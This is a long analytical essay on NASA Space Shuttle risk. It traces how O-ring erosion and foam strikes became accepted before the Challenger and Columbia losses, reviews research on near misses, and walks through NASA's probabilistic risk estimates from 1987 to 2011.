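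Many managers still believed that the joint had a backup. Glynn Lunney, who ran the programme at Johnson, testified that he had expected the second ring to work unless the parts happened to fit together unusually badly. The waiver contained no such statement, but Thiokol and Marshall kept citing the second ring as a reason to fly long after NASA had officially stopped counting on it.

### How erosion became a precedent

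Nobody mentioned the erosion on the second flight at the reviews for the third. Serious discussion began in March 1984, after flight 41-B returned with erosion in two joints. Within a week of Thiokol's first presentation, Marshall managers were calling erosion "acceptable", relying on the 5 percent margin from Thiokol's calculation and test.

Headquarters approved the next flight on that basis. It also told Mulloy, the booster manager, to have the joints reviewed, but it handled this outside the Flight Readiness Review, so the work didn't have to be finished before launch. The response was due at the end of May 1984, but Thiokol and Marshall didn't give it until August 1985, after nine more flights.

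The table lists every flight with erosion before Challenger's last. It is based on the commission's study of the review documents.

| Flight | Deepest erosion (inches) | What officials told the headquarters review |
|---|---|---|
| STS-2, November 1981 | 0.053 | Nothing |
| 41-B, February 1984 | 0.040 | Erosion is "acceptable" |
| 41-C, April 1984 | 0.034 | Nothing |
| 41-D, August 1984 | 0.046 | Erosion is "allowable" |
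| 51-C, January 1985 | 0.038 | An "acceptable risk" |
| 51-D, April 1985 | 0.068 | Nothing |
| 51-B, April 1985 | 0.171 | The problem is "closed" |
| 51-G, June 1985 | 0.023 | Nothing |
| 51-I, August 1985 | 0.064 | "Within experience base" |
| 61-A, October 1985 | 0.075 | "Within previously accepted experience" |
| 61-B, November 1985 | 0.039 | "No 61-B flight anomalies" |
| 61-C, January 1986 | 0.011 | "No 61-C Flight Anomalies" |

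In an 18-page briefing at Marshall after 51-C, Thiokol said that cold had made blow-by more likely. Nine days later, headquarters saw a one-page version that left out temperature. It called the risk acceptable because of "limited exposure and redundancy" and cited the earlier review of 41-C as justification.

The damage on 51-B worried Mulloy enough that he imposed a launch constraint, which required the problem to be resolved, or explained away, before each flight. He then waived the constraint every time, for six flights in a row before Challenger's last, and neither the programme manager nor the head of space flight knew about the waivers. He told the commission that waiving it involved checking whether the latest damage was "within our experience base". In December 1985 Thiokol asked NASA to close the problem, though its engineers were still looking for a fix. Brian Russell, the engineer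 who drafted the request, said he did so "because I was asked to do it". Five days before the Challenger launch, Marshall's tracking system listed the problem as closed, which Mulloy later called a mistake.

Severe damage on one flight became a permanent part of the experience base and made lesser damage on later flights look less alarming. On 61-A, a nozzle ring lost 0.075 inches of rubber, more than the 0.070 inches that a revised model had given as the maximum possible, and more than on any earlier flight except 51-B. Officials could call the loss normal only because the damage on 51-B had been so much worse.

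### An "operational" Shuttle

NASA declared the Shuttle "fully operational" after only four launches, according to a 1988 Los Angeles Times article. Four flights were far too few to support much confidence. A vehicle with a 1 in 10 risk of loss per flight has a 66 percent chance of surviving four flights (0.9⁴), and even one with a 1 in 2 risk has a 6 percent chance.

President Reagan announced in July 1982 that the programme's first priority was to make the Shuttle fully operational and cost-effective. NASA planned to reach 24 flights a year by 1990. It flew nine missions in 1985 and had scheduled 15 for 1986, with largely the same staff and equipment. The commission found that some contract workers at the launch site worked 72 hours a week or more. NASA had cut $83.3 million from a $285.3 million budget for spare parts and other orbiter supplies, and technicians took 45 parts from other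 orbiters to prepare Challenger for its last flight.

The schedule also left less time to learn from each flight. Headquarters held its review for Challenger's last launch while the previous mission, 61-C, was still in orbit. Mulloy reported "No 61-C Flight Anomalies" at the review before anyone had examined the boosters. Inspectors finished examining them four days later and found damage in three joints.

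The commission found no evidence that anyone outside NASA had pressed for the launch on 28 January. The pressure came from the programme's own plans and budgets. The House Committee on Science and Technology, which held its own inquiry, thought Congress and the White House had helped create that pressure.

### Why the warnings did not stop the flights

The commission mainly blamed communication and management. The people who approved Challenger's last launch didn't know the recent history of the O-rings or that Thiokol's engineers opposed the launch. The commission concluded that they would very probably have waited if they had known all the facts. Nobody had invited a safety specialist to the conference call the night before the launch. The commission was surprised that no witness had mentioned the safety staff in many hours of testimony.

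According to Jones, the sociologist Diane Vaughan began with a theory that competitive pressure leads organisations to break rules, but found that many apparent violations at NASA had followed the rules. A waiver, for instance, was an ordinary decision made at the end of a formal risk assessment. She concluded that conformity had caused the disaster.

Vaughan calls this process the normalization of deviance, in which people come to accept as normal what they once saw as a departure from a design's expected performance. In *System Effects*, she explains why each step seemed reasonable at the time. A flight with damage was often followed by one with less or none, so engineers thought they had understood the problem. When much worse damage occurred, the circumstances seemed too unusual to recur. Once damage was frequent, engineers took it as a sign that the booster joint was behaving as predicted,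 and safe landings reinforced these beliefs.

Vaughan thinks two features of NASA kept the process going. One was a "culture of production", in which meeting the schedule was part of doing the job well. NASA stopped flying for clear dangers, such as a cracked fuel duct in a main engine, but not to study an ambiguous problem that the Shuttle seemed to tolerate. The other was "structural secrecy". Senior officials depended on the booster engineers for both the data and its interpretation, so they mostly confirmed what the engineers had concluded, even though nobody was deliberately hiding anything.

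Starbuck and Milliken (1988) argue in *Challenger: Fine-Tuning the Odds Until Something Breaks* that engineers and managers have partly conflicting goals and that both learn from experience. After a run of successes, they believe failure is less likely, so they adjust the system, for example by trimming a safety margin that no longer seems necessary. These adjustments make failure more likely and continue until something serious goes wrong.

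A made-up example shows how long this can go unnoticed. Suppose the risk of loss starts at 1 in 1,000 and rises by 20 percent after every safe flight. By the 25th flight it is

0.001 × 1.2²⁴ ≈ 0.08

or about 1 in 13. Yet the chance of getting through the first 24 flights safely is about 67 percent. The organisation would probably have a perfect record while its risk rose eightyfold.

### What the documents support

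Communication about the joint clearly failed within NASA. Milton Silveira, the agency's chief engineer, said that if he had known in 1982 that the joint lacked a reliable backup, he would have insisted on a new design at once. John Young, the chief astronaut, wrote of "the secret seal, which no one that we know knew about". Vaughan's statement that everyone at the agency knew about the problem is therefore too strong.

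Headquarters didn't stop the flights after the August 1985 briefing on the field joints. Thiokol and Marshall described the lack of a good second seal in the joints as "most critical", but said it was safe to continue flying. Better communication would have changed little if the people communicating had already decided that the risk was acceptable.

Boisjoly's testimony is some of the best evidence for Vaughan's view, because he was one of the engineers most worried about the joint. He told the commission that tests in which the second ring kept contact early in ignition had been his "comfort basis of continuing to fly under normal circumstances". He used "normal" to mean within the range of past experience, and he objected to the Challenger launch because the cold was outside that range.

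Her account fits the second half of 1985 less well. Engineers at Thiokol were growing more alarmed while official reviews recorded less concern. In October Robert Ebeling, a manager there, began a report with the word "HELP!", and he later told colleagues that the company should stop shipping boosters. He admitted that he hadn't said so "to the right people". Marshall had also broken at least one NASA rule by failing to report launch constraints to the programme manager at Johnson.

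The fine-tuning theory also fits part of the history. It predicts changes like the lighter booster cases, though it's hard to show that earlier successes led NASA to lighten the cases. The higher leak-check pressure doesn't fit well, because NASA raised it to make the joint safer.

Jones thinks all these explanations miss the main cause, the Shuttle's dangerous design, which had no escape system. He draws on Normal Accident Theory, which holds that complex and tightly connected systems will sometimes fail however well people run them. With a risk of about 1 in 100 per flight, NASA was likely to lose a Shuttle eventually.

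That explains well why NASA was likely to have some accident, but not why it kept flying with this fault. The joint could be fixed, and after the redesign the Shuttle made 110 flights without a booster failure. If the boosters had still failed once in 25 flights on average, the chance of 110 flights without a failure would have been about 1 percent.

### Experiments on near misses

Researchers can test how a near miss affects decisions by running an experiment in which only one of two groups learns about it, whereas historical documents cannot show what people would have decided without the earlier safe flights.

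In *How near-misses influence decision making under risk*, Dillon and Tinsley (2008) asked participants, including students and NASA employees and contractors, to rate the manager of an uncrewed spacecraft project. The manager took the same shortcuts in every version of the story, but the mission either succeeded, was nearly ruined by a flaw and saved by luck, or failed. Students and NASA participants both made the mistake of rating the manager about as highly after a near miss as after a success, and much lower after a failure.

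In Dillon and Tinsley's second set of experiments, participants controlled a rover on Mars and had to choose whether to stop or drive on through dangerous conditions. Everyone saw the same failure data, but one group also received a paragraph about earlier near misses. That group was more willing to take the risk.

These experiments are strong evidence that near-miss information can cause riskier choices, because the groups otherwise had the same information. They are weaker evidence about NASA, because reading a short story or driving an imaginary rover is different from approving a launch with seven people aboard, and because the experiments tested individuals rather than an organisation with several levels of review.

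Later studies found that people's response to a near miss depends on how they interpret it. Schneier (2015), in *The Effects of Near Misses on Risk Decision-Making*, reproduces the summary of a 2012 study by Tinsley, Dillon and Matthew Cronin. People who saw a near miss as a disaster that didn't happen underestimated the danger and took more risks. Seeing it as a disaster that almost happened had the opposite effect. The study covered hurricanes and deep-water oil drilling, among other hazards, so the effect isn't limited to spacecraft.

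Evidence from real behaviour is more mixed. In 1996 Hurricane Bertha missed South Carolina, and Hurricane Fran threatened it soon afterwards. Dillon's *Close encounters* describes a study by Kirstin Dow and Susan Cutter, who looked for people ignoring the warning about Fran because Bertha had missed, and found no such effect.

Peter Madsen, Dillon and Tinsley studied airline data from 1990 to 2007. According to Claims Journal's *Airlines Learn From Accident Close Calls, Room for Improvement Still Needed* (2015), airlines learned from near misses in recognised categories that had already caused accidents, but could miss the lessons of other near misses. O-ring erosion resembled those other near misses because it had never destroyed a Shuttle before Challenger.

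Much of this research comes from the same small group, so if other researchers successfully repeated the original experiments, that would strengthen the evidence more than another study by the same team. Tinsley and Dillon have also received NASA funding for their work. In 2023 Tinsley still concluded that organisations often fail to learn from near misses, sometimes because of bad leadership and sometimes because of more basic psychology.

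### Lower risk, or more willingness to take it

A safe flight can make people more willing to launch in two ways. They may think the risk has gone down, or they may become more comfortable with the same risk. A simple rule separates them:

launch if *p* < *t*

A safe flight without damage is a good reason to lower the estimated probability of losing the vehicle, but only slightly. It isn't a reason to raise the highest probability that managers will accept, which should depend on the value of the mission and how bad it would be to lose the crew.

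Dillon and Tinsley distinguish the risk that people calculate from the risk that they feel, and their work suggests that felt risk may matter more in practice. They argue that near misses make people feel safer, so someone can give the same probability as before and still make a riskier choice. If they are right, showing managers a better calculation may not be enough to change their decision.

NASA's reviewers did not state a probability for the joints at each review, so it is hard to tell whether they thought the risk had fallen or had become willing to tolerate more of it. Their language suggests both. Declaring the 51-B problem "closed" implied that the risk had fallen, while "acceptable risk" was a judgement about what NASA would tolerate. When a member of the commission suggested to Mulloy that NASA had raised its limit as the damage grew, Mulloy agreed that it had in the case where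 a primary ring failed to seal.

NASA's figure of 1 in 100,000 did not come from the flight record, so successful flights may have mattered mainly because they made people feel that nobody needed to check the figure.

### Foam strikes and the loss of Columbia

Columbia's accident followed a similar history. NASA had originally treated loose foam as a serious danger because the heat shield was so delicate that a light press of a thumbnail could mark it. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board's *Decision Making at NASA* (2003) notes that the Shuttle's design requirements ruled out shedding debris. Yet foam may have come off on every mission. The Board's *History As Cause* (2003) reports that the left bipod ramp, the piece of foam that struck Columbia, had come loose on about 10 percent of the flights for which there was visible evidence.

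Technicians repaired the damage after each landing, and NASA gradually came to see foam strikes as a maintenance problem rather than a threat to the crew, despite serious warnings. Big Think recounts that in December 1988, insulation from a booster gouged about 700 tiles on Atlantis and knocked one off. In October 2002, two flights before Columbia's last, foam from the bipod ramp dented a booster. NASA had classed earlier foam losses from that ramp as in-flight anomalies, which required a formal resolution. This time it assigned a less urgent action, and at the next review officials declared the Shuttle safe to fly.

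Six known losses of foam from the left bipod ramp before Columbia's last flight had done no fatal harm. That was weak evidence of safety. By the same method that gave the upper limit for 24 flights, the highest chance of disaster per loss was

1 − 0.05^(1/6) ≈ 0.39

If the ramp shed foam on a tenth of flights, the safe landings were consistent with a risk of about 4 percent per flight from that foam alone. The true risk was probably much lower, but NASA needed impact tests and analysis to show that.

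The Columbia Accident Investigation Board gave organisational causes as much weight as the foam strike. It criticised NASA for relying on past success instead of sound engineering, and for barriers that kept safety concerns from reaching decision-makers. It also found that people throughout the organisation had tolerated foam problems without enough engineering justification, while safety staff stayed silent.

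NASA had tried to fix these weaknesses after Challenger. It recorded anomalies more systematically and brought astronauts into management. But its new safety office never got the direct authority the commission had recommended, and the safety offices at NASA's centres still got their money from the programmes they were supposed to check. Budget cuts later reduced the safety staff. Vaughan adds that the run of successful missions made those cuts seem reasonable, and that the need to build the International Space Station kept up the pressure to fly on time.

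### Did hindsight pick the examples?

The Columbia accident was not an independent test of Vaughan's explanation, so the similarity between its history and Challenger's supports her explanation less strongly than it seems to. She worked on the Columbia board's staff, and the board deliberately compared its findings with her account of Challenger. To her credit, she had argued before the Columbia accident that NASA had not removed the causes of the first one, but she gave only a general warning and did not identify foam.

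A bigger problem is that the Shuttle had anomalies on every mission, and NASA accepted many of them without anyone getting hurt. Investigators who start with an accident and work backwards will probably find that NASA had seen the fault before and decided to live with it. Suppose this would be true of 80 percent of Shuttle accidents even if accepting anomalies did not make the vehicle any more dangerous, and of all accidents if Vaughan is right. Finding such a history twice would favour her explanation by only

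(1 ÷ 0.8)² ≈ 1.6

The 80 percent is a guess, but it shows why the comparison with harmless anomalies matters. Tamuz (2004), in *Understanding Accident Precursors*, describes the same difficulty in other industries, where it can be hard to tell after a single accident whether the conditions that came before it were warnings or coincidences.

Jones accuses both official investigations of hindsight bias. Vaughan also recognises the problem, and notes that after Columbia it was hard to see which accidents NASA's reforms had prevented.

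Feynman's objection to accepting damage that the designers had not expected doesn't rely on hindsight, though. It applies to foam loss as well as O-ring erosion, and can be made without knowing which fault will cause an accident. The near-miss experiments also avoid hindsight because researchers chose the conditions in advance.

In aviation, analysts once identified a danger in time. NASA runs a confidential system in which pilots report incidents that did no harm. Tamuz describes how its analysts noticed that skilled pilots had almost lost control in the turbulent air behind Boeing 757s, even when they kept the required distance. The analysts recognised this pattern without knowing which reports would later prove important. Their warning did not reach the right officials, who acted only after several accidents.

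After Columbia, NASA set up an engineering centre to re-examine recurring anomalies that earlier reviewers had judged safe. Its reviews could provide some of the missing evidence, because they would include accepted problems that had never caused an accident. If many of the old judgements proved wrong, that would be much stronger evidence for normalization of deviance than two accidents are.

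## NASA's formal risk estimates from Challenger to the last flights

After the Challenger accident, NASA began to calculate the Shuttle's risk instead of relying on engineering judgment alone. Its mean estimates between 1987 and 2010 ranged from 1 in 55 to 1 in 234 per flight, all more than 400 times higher than the old figure of 1 in 100,000. The lowest estimate, 1 in 234 from 1998, left out some of the largest hazards. Once analysts included those hazards, the estimates stayed between about 1 in 60 and 1 in 90.

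### Why the critical items list had no total

NASA's Critical Items List graded each part by the worst effect its failure could have. A part was Criticality 1 if its failure alone could destroy the vehicle, and Criticality 1R if it had a backup. According to the National Research Council's *Post-Challenger Evaluation of Space Shuttle Risk Assessment and Management* (1988), NASA's rules treated all these items alike, regardless of how likely each was to fail.

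Adding the missing failure rates would not have fixed the list, because the analyses behind it mostly followed one failure at a time and could miss accidents caused by several failures in different systems. The analyses also ignored human error and software faults as causes of failure. The council urged NASA to adopt probabilistic risk assessment as early as possible, but not to put the numbers ahead of sound technical judgment.

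NASA first tried the method on two systems, the orbiter's auxiliary power units and the equipment that pressurised its main propulsion system. Paté-Cornell and Dillon report that a few listed items accounted for most of the risk, and that the trials revealed important failure scenarios NASA had missed. Items graded below Criticality 1 contributed as much as 30 percent of the risk. An extra power unit could add danger because it carried more hydrazine fuel, which might leak and burn.

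### A small worked example

A probabilistic risk assessment traces many possible accidents from beginning to end. Each accident starts with an initiating event, such as a leak or a power failure. An event tree then branches at every point where two outcomes are possible.

A hypothetical spacecraft's main power supply fails on 1 flight in 20. It has two backup generators, and either one is enough. If both backups also fail, the crew must land on batteries and has an even chance of landing in time.

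The analyst needs the probability that the backup power fails, and gets it from a fault tree, which works backwards from a failure to its causes. Backup power fails if the first generator fails *and* the second one fails. If each fails 1 time in 20, and the two failures have nothing to do with each other, the chance is

0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025

or 1 in 400. But identical generators may share a batch of fuel, a design flaw or a careless technician. Suppose that one failure in ten has a common cause that disables both. The fault tree now needs an *or*: either the generators fail separately, or the common cause stops them together.

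P(backup fails) ≈ 0.045² + 0.005 ≈ 0.007

The risk has nearly tripled, to about 1 in 140. A third generator would almost eliminate the first term, but it would not change the second if the common cause disabled all three generators.

The event tree combines these numbers:

| Backup power | Landing on batteries | Outcome | Probability per flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Works | Not needed | Safe | 0.05 × 0.993 ≈ 0.0497 |
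| Fails | Succeeds | Safe | 0.05 × 0.007 × 0.5 = 0.000175 |
| Fails | Fails | Loss | 0.05 × 0.007 × 0.5 = 0.000175 |

This scenario destroys the craft about once in 5,700 flights. The analyst adds it to all the others. If an engine explosion has a probability of 1 in 1,000 and fatal heat-shield damage 1 in 800, the total is

0.000175 + 0.001 + 0.00125 ≈ 0.0024

or about 1 in 410. Adding slightly overstates the risk, since a craft can only be lost once, but the error is tiny when the probabilities are this small.

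Nobody knows the inputs exactly, so the analyst gives each one a range and repeats the calculation thousands of times with different values from those ranges. The mean estimate is the average of the results, and the 90 percent range covers the middle 90 percent of them. That range reflects uncertainty about the inputs but not about accidents that the analyst left out of the model.

### Ten estimates in 23 years

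NASA's chart of its own assessments gives these means for loss of crew and vehicle:

| Year | Mean risk per flight | Scope |
|---|---|---|
| 1987 | 1 in 70 | Uncertain; the pilot studies of that time each covered one system |
| 1988 | 1 in 55 | Galileo study: ascent only |
| 1993 | 1 in 73 | Update of the Galileo study with newer evidence |
| 1995 | 1 in 131 | First attempt at a whole mission, but without meteoroids and orbital debris |
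| 1998 | 1 in 234 | Three orbiter systems and the propulsion elements, without integration |
| 2003 | 1 in 78 | First version of a new model, begun in 2001 |
| 2004–05 | 1 in 61 | Revision of the new model |
| 2005 | 1 in 67 | Further revision, for a nine-day mission without docking or aborted ascents |
| 2009 | 1 in 85 | Docking, aborted ascents, heat-shield repair and crew rescue included |
| 2010 | 1 in 89 | Revision of the 2009 model |

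Other sources give different numbers for some of the same studies, often because they report the median instead of the mean. Paté-Cornell and Dillon give the Galileo study's median as 1 in 78, compared with the mean of 1 in 55. The mean is higher than the median, the middle of the possible values, because a small chance that the risk is very high pulls it up. If the values followed a bell curve on a logarithmic scale, as risk analysts often assume, this gap would imply a 90 percent range from about 1 in 310 to 1 in 20. Despite the high chance of losing the Shuttle, the Galileo study concluded that the spacecraft's plutonium posed little risk to the public.

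*Probabilistic risk assessment of the Space Shuttle*, the 1995 study by the contractor SAIC, used a fault tree to combine the risks from the main parts of the vehicle and from landing. The National Academies' *Risk Management Strategy* calls both 1 in 145 and 1 in 131 the study's median, but its breakdown by phase of flight shows that 1 in 131 was the mean.

That explains one number in The New York Times' *NASA Puts Shuttle Mission's Risk at 1 in 100* (2005), which lists NASA's successive estimates as 1 in 50, 145, 161, 254 and 123. Its figure for 1998 is 1 in 254, not 1 in 234, which could be another median or a mistake. The newspaper also reported a rough new estimate of 1 in 100 for that summer's flight, a lower risk than the 1 in 61 and 1 in 67 that NASA's analysts calculated around the same time.

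### Why the risk seemed to fall and then rise

Between 1993 and 1998 the estimated risk fell by more than two-thirds. Some of that decline was probably real, because NASA had redesigned the booster joints after Challenger and kept improving other parts of the vehicle. But the scope of the studies also changed, so the published totals do not show how much those improvements contributed.

Safe flights also lowered the estimate, since analysts used the flight record to update their failure rates. The Shuttle made 34 flights without a loss from 1994 through 1998. Even if the 1993 figure carried only as much weight as one loss in 73 flights, adding 34 safe flights would change it to one in 107, still more than twice the risk that NASA calculated in 1998.

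The hazards left out of the studies mattered more. The 1995 assessment omitted meteoroids and orbital debris, the fragments of old spacecraft and rockets that circle the Earth. NASA later allowed this hazard to add a risk of up to 1 in 200 on any one mission. The National Academies added that to the other risks:

1/131 + 1/200 ≈ 1/79

This almost matches the 2003 estimate of 1 in 78. The agreement is partly luck, because 1 in 200 was an upper limit and the typical mission carried less risk. It still shows that an estimate with one omission could leave out a large share of the risk.

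NASA produced the 1998 figure itself, using new software called the Quantitative Risk Assessment System. The Johnson Space Center analysed the orbiter, and Marshall analysed the boosters, main engines and external tank. Paté-Cornell and Dillon, who describe an expert review of this work, say that the teams used different rules for choosing what to include, so their results were not directly comparable. The software could not properly handle common causes or outside events, and the analysts mostly assumed that astronauts made no mistakes. These gaps understated the risk, but the teams also generally assumed that every failure of a critical part led to an accident, which overstated it. The reviewers could not tell whether the total was too high or too low.

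Later numbers suggest that it was much too low. NASA's 2005 model put the risk from launch debris hitting the heat shield at 1 in 250, and the risk from meteoroids and orbital debris at 1 in 320. If the 1998 study left out both, adding them gives

1/234 + 1/250 + 1/320 ≈ 1/88

That is close to NASA's estimates from the last years of Shuttle flights. The calculation mixes two models, so it's only a rough check, but missing hazards could explain most of the difference.

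NASA's *Space Shuttle Independent Assessment Team* (2000) advised managers to use the software to rank risks and to put less weight on its absolute numbers. It also found that NASA was not updating risks after near misses. Technicians had used pins to plug damaged tubes in the main engines' fuel injectors about 200 times. Nineteen pins had shot out without rupturing an engine nozzle, which suggested a rate of about 1 in 10, but nobody put this rate into the risk assessment. In July 1999, on flight STS-93, another pin shot out and ruptured the nozzle.

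NASA's estimates of the risk had started to rise before Columbia was lost. The New York Times reports that new assessments early in the decade had raised the estimate to 1 in 123, about twice the 1998 figure. Work on the model that gave 1 in 78 began in March 2001, but analysts presented its first results in May 2003, three months after the accident.

The Columbia accident raised the estimate more by revealing how dangerous launch debris was than by adding another loss to the count. Starting with one loss in 234 flights and adding the next 20 flights, including Columbia's last, gives two losses in 254, which would have raised the estimate only to 1 in 127. A NASA spokesman said in 2005 that the estimated danger had increased "because we have a better understanding" of the Shuttle. These studies contain no evidence that the vehicle itself had become three times as dangerous since 1998.

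### The study of the heat-shield tiles

In 1988 NASA gave Elisabeth Paté-Cornell, a risk analyst at Stanford University, the chance to study part of the Shuttle. According to Stanford News, she chose the heat-shield tiles instead of the O-rings because she expected NASA to work hard on the cause of the last accident and wanted to prevent the next one. She and her student Paul Fischbeck used data from the first 33 flights and delivered their report in December 1990.

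Their method, which *Risk Management for the Tiles of the Space Shuttle* (1994) summarises, divided the orbiter's surface into zones. For each zone they multiplied four probabilities:

P(loss) = P(a tile comes off) × P(neighbouring tiles follow) × P(heat burns through the gap) × P(the damage disables a critical system)

Each later step depended on the earlier ones, so a larger gap, for example, made a burn-through more likely. They then added the results for all the zones. A tile could contribute a lot to the total risk because debris often hit it, because the heat there was intense, or because it covered something vital, such as a hydraulic line.

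*On Signals, Response, and Risk Mitigation* (Paté-Cornell, 2004) describes how analysts overlaid the damage maps from all 33 flights and found a cluster of hits under the right wing. A fuel line ran along that side of the external tank, and small pieces of foam insulation were coming loose where the line was attached. The analysts also obtained predicted paths for falling foam, which showed that pieces from the top or middle of the tank could hit tiles under the wings.

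NASA could easily overlook the risk from foam because Marshall managed the tank and Kennedy managed the tiles. The tiles' bonds were another weakness. Technicians had found a few poorly attached tiles that could still pass the standard pull test. One technician, hurrying to finish, had spat into the glue to make it set faster, which could weaken the bond later.

The study put the risk of losing the Shuttle because of the tiles at about 1 in 1,000 per flight, or roughly 10 percent of the total risk. About 15 percent of the tiles accounted for 85 percent of that tile risk. The average tile in this group was therefore about 32 times as dangerous as the average tile outside it:

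(0.85 ÷ 0.15) ÷ (0.15 ÷ 0.85) ≈ 32

This was useful even if the total was wrong, because technicians inspected only 10 percent of the tiles in detail before each flight and now had a map of where to start. Kennedy used the map and, according to Stanford Magazine's *Diagnosing the Shuttle Disaster* (2003), also did special testing on zones of tiles. NASA raised the technicians' pay, which reduced turnover. But managers at Johnson, who set the maintenance procedures, decided that the study did not justify changing them. By the time of the Columbia accident, NASA still had no effective way to test the tile bonds without damaging them, and astronauts still could not repair the heat shield in orbit.

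NASA also thought the estimate of tile risk was too high, because several flights had lost no tiles. A contractor redid the calculation using the number of tiles lost in flight instead of the number with weak bonds. Only one tile had come off in 68 flights, and the estimate fell to 1 in 3,000. Then two more came off, and it returned to about 1 in 1,000. Paté-Cornell argues that weak bonds were the better warning sign because technicians could find them before a tile fell off. The recalculation supports her argument, since a single lost tile could change the estimate so much. The count of lost tiles was also uncertain, as Paté-Cornell and Dillon say that two had already failed in flight by the early 1990s.

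The study did not predict the Columbia accident in detail. It generally left out the wings' carbon panels, where the foam struck. NASA could have followed the recommendations about tiles perfectly and still left those panels vulnerable. But better control of the foam might have protected both the tiles and the panels. A way to repair damage in orbit might also have given Columbia's crew a better chance. The day after the accident, NASA asked Paté-Cornell for a copy of the report because it had lost its own.

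### The 2009 assessment

NASA's new model grew into the most complete assessment of the Shuttle's risk. Almost 200 engineers, astronauts, analysts and others contributed, and outside experts reviewed its methods. *2009 Space Shuttle Probabilistic Risk Assessment Overview*, by Hamlin, Canga and colleagues, gives a mean risk of 1 in 85 per flight, with a 90 percent range from 1 in 123 to 1 in 59.

Five scenarios accounted for two-thirds of the risk:

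| Scenario | Risk in the 2005 model | Risk in the 2009 model | Share of the 2009 total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Meteoroid or orbital debris hits the orbiter | 1 in 320 | 1 in 277 | 31% |
| Main engine fails catastrophically | 1 in 670 | 1 in 652 | 13% |
| Launch debris damages the heat shield | 1 in 250 | 1 in 840 | 10% |
| Crew makes a fatal error during entry | 1 in 910 | 1 in 1,220 | 7% |
| Solid rocket motor fails catastrophically | 1 in 1,530 | 1 in 1,530 | 6% |

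The engine estimate was fairly close to Feynman's minimum of 1 in 500 and about 150 times the 1 in 100,000 that Lovingood had given him. Even after NASA redesigned the boosters, its estimate for their motors was 65 times the booster risk it had assumed before Challenger.

The risk from launch debris fell the most, by about 70 percent. Hamlin and colleagues attribute half of the drop to less foam coming off the tank, and half to inspection and repair in orbit and the possibility of rescuing the crew. The risk from orbital debris stayed about the same because two changes happened to offset each other. Engineers learned after Columbia that the wing panels were easier to damage than they had thought, which would have doubled the estimate, but the new repair and rescue options lowered it again.

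Other risk estimates changed more because of data than because of hardware. A crack in the turbine wheel of an auxiliary power unit became one of the ten largest risks after analysts found that the old failure probabilities were poorly supported. The estimated probability that a common cause would disable the auxiliary power units during entry almost doubled, to 1 in 7,350, when analysts reviewed the evidence.

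The model also distinguished when an accident began from when it destroyed the vehicle. About 86 percent of the risk came from accidents that began during ascent or in orbit, but 53 percent of losses would happen during entry, as Columbia's did. About 40 percent of the risk came from accidents in which the crew might have time to recover if they could find and control the problem before returning to Earth. NASA could not have identified these accidents from a count of critical parts.

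The assessment covered the flight from liftoff until the wheels stopped. It left out spacewalks, cargo hazards, accidents on the ground before launch and some emergency procedures. It also assumed a mission of 11.4 days, although flights after Columbia averaged 13.6. If the risk from orbital debris grew in proportion to time in space, the longer missions would have raised the total risk from 1 in 85 to about 1 in 80.

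Hamlin and colleagues say that the estimate agrees well with the flight record, which then stood at two losses in 129 flights, or 1 in 65. The agreement is weak confirmation, partly because the analysts had used flight data in the model. The record also covered the Shuttle's whole history, while the estimate described the vehicle after NASA had improved it. The 22 safe flights after Columbia add little evidence, because even if the risk had been 1 in 30 per flight, there would have been a 47 percent chance of 22 safe flights in a row.

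The 90 percent range also deserves some caution. The 1995 study had given 1 in 76 as the high end of its range, but ten years later NASA's mean estimate was a higher 1 in 61. The earlier range could not allow for hazards that the model omitted or that analysts did not yet understand. In a 2009 study of whether to keep flying the Shuttle, NASA wrote that these assessments were better for comparing risks than for producing one absolute number. The study quoted an older version of the model, with a mean of 1 in 77 and a wider 90 percent range, from 1 in 130 to 1 in 45.

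## How the early flights were later put at about 1 in 10

By 2010 NASA's risk model put the chance of losing a Shuttle at about 1 in 90 per flight. That figure was for a Shuttle with redesigned boosters, less loose foam and a way to repair its heat shield in orbit. In 2011 Hamlin used the model to estimate the risk before those changes, and got 1 in 12 for the first flight and about 1 in 10 for the flights leading up to the loss of Challenger.

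### Running the final model backwards

Hamlin started with NASA's then-current probabilistic risk assessment and identified flights where a redesign or another event had changed the risk. A chart reproduced by Benjamin and colleagues marks 14 of these flights, from STS-1 in April 1981 to STS-133 in February 2011. For each one, Hamlin changed the assessment to match the hardware and safeguards of the time, recalculated the probability of each possible accident, and added up the probabilities.

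Hamlin modeled the 1981 Shuttle by removing later design changes while keeping what had since been learned about how the Shuttle could fail. The model had the old booster joints and no way to repair the Shuttle in orbit. It also included failure probabilities for those joints and for foam damage that nobody could have calculated in 1981.

Columbia flew its first mission in April 1981 with a software fault that nobody knew about. The fault appeared on 30 September, when all four main computers in a simulator locked up while astronauts training for the second mission were practising an emergency landing in Spain. Orr (2015), in *Space Shuttle Flight Software Potential Loss of Crew Errors*, traces it to code that could restart before it had finished. The trigger was unlikely, since all three main engines had to fail and the computers had to detect the third failure between 0.91 and 1.42 seconds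 after the second. In the simulator, the backup computer took over successfully.

Orr's analysis of such errors led NASA to add software to its risk model. In Hamlin's results, there was a 1 in 600 chance that a software error would destroy the Shuttle during ascent on its first flight, in 1981, and that the ejection seats would fail to save the crew. For STS-133, the software risk was 1 in 4,400. Software made up about 2 percent of the total risk on both flights, because the other risks had fallen by roughly as much. Even so, the software risk on the first flight was more than 150 times what NASA's managers had believed the risk of the whole Shuttle to be.

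The main results are these:

| Flights | Retrospective risk per flight |
|---|---|
| STS-1, April 1981 | 1 in 12 |
| The 10th to the 25th flight, ending with the loss of Challenger | 1 in 10 |
| First flights after the booster redesign, 1988 | About 1 in 17 |
| STS-133, February 2011 | 1 in 90 |

The figure for 1988 follows from a drop of about 40 percent that Benjamin and colleagues read from Hamlin's results.

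Pearlman (2011), in *First shuttle flights had 1 in 9 chance of tragedy*, quotes a Florida Today article that put the risk at 1 in 9 on each of the first nine flights and 1 in 10 on each of the next 16. The 1 in 9 figure conflicts with the estimate of 1 in 12 for the first flight. The article appeared in February 2011, and Westgard (2011), in *Re-assessing Risk Assessment*, noted that the full study would not come out until later that year. Hamlin may therefore have revised the early figures before publishing them. The newspaper may also have given one number for a group of flights whose risks differed.

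The choice between the two sets of figures makes little difference. The newspaper's figures imply 2.6 expected losses in the first 25 flights. A risk of 1 in 12 on each of the first four flights and 1 in 10 on each of the rest implies 2.4.

### Why the risk moved in steps

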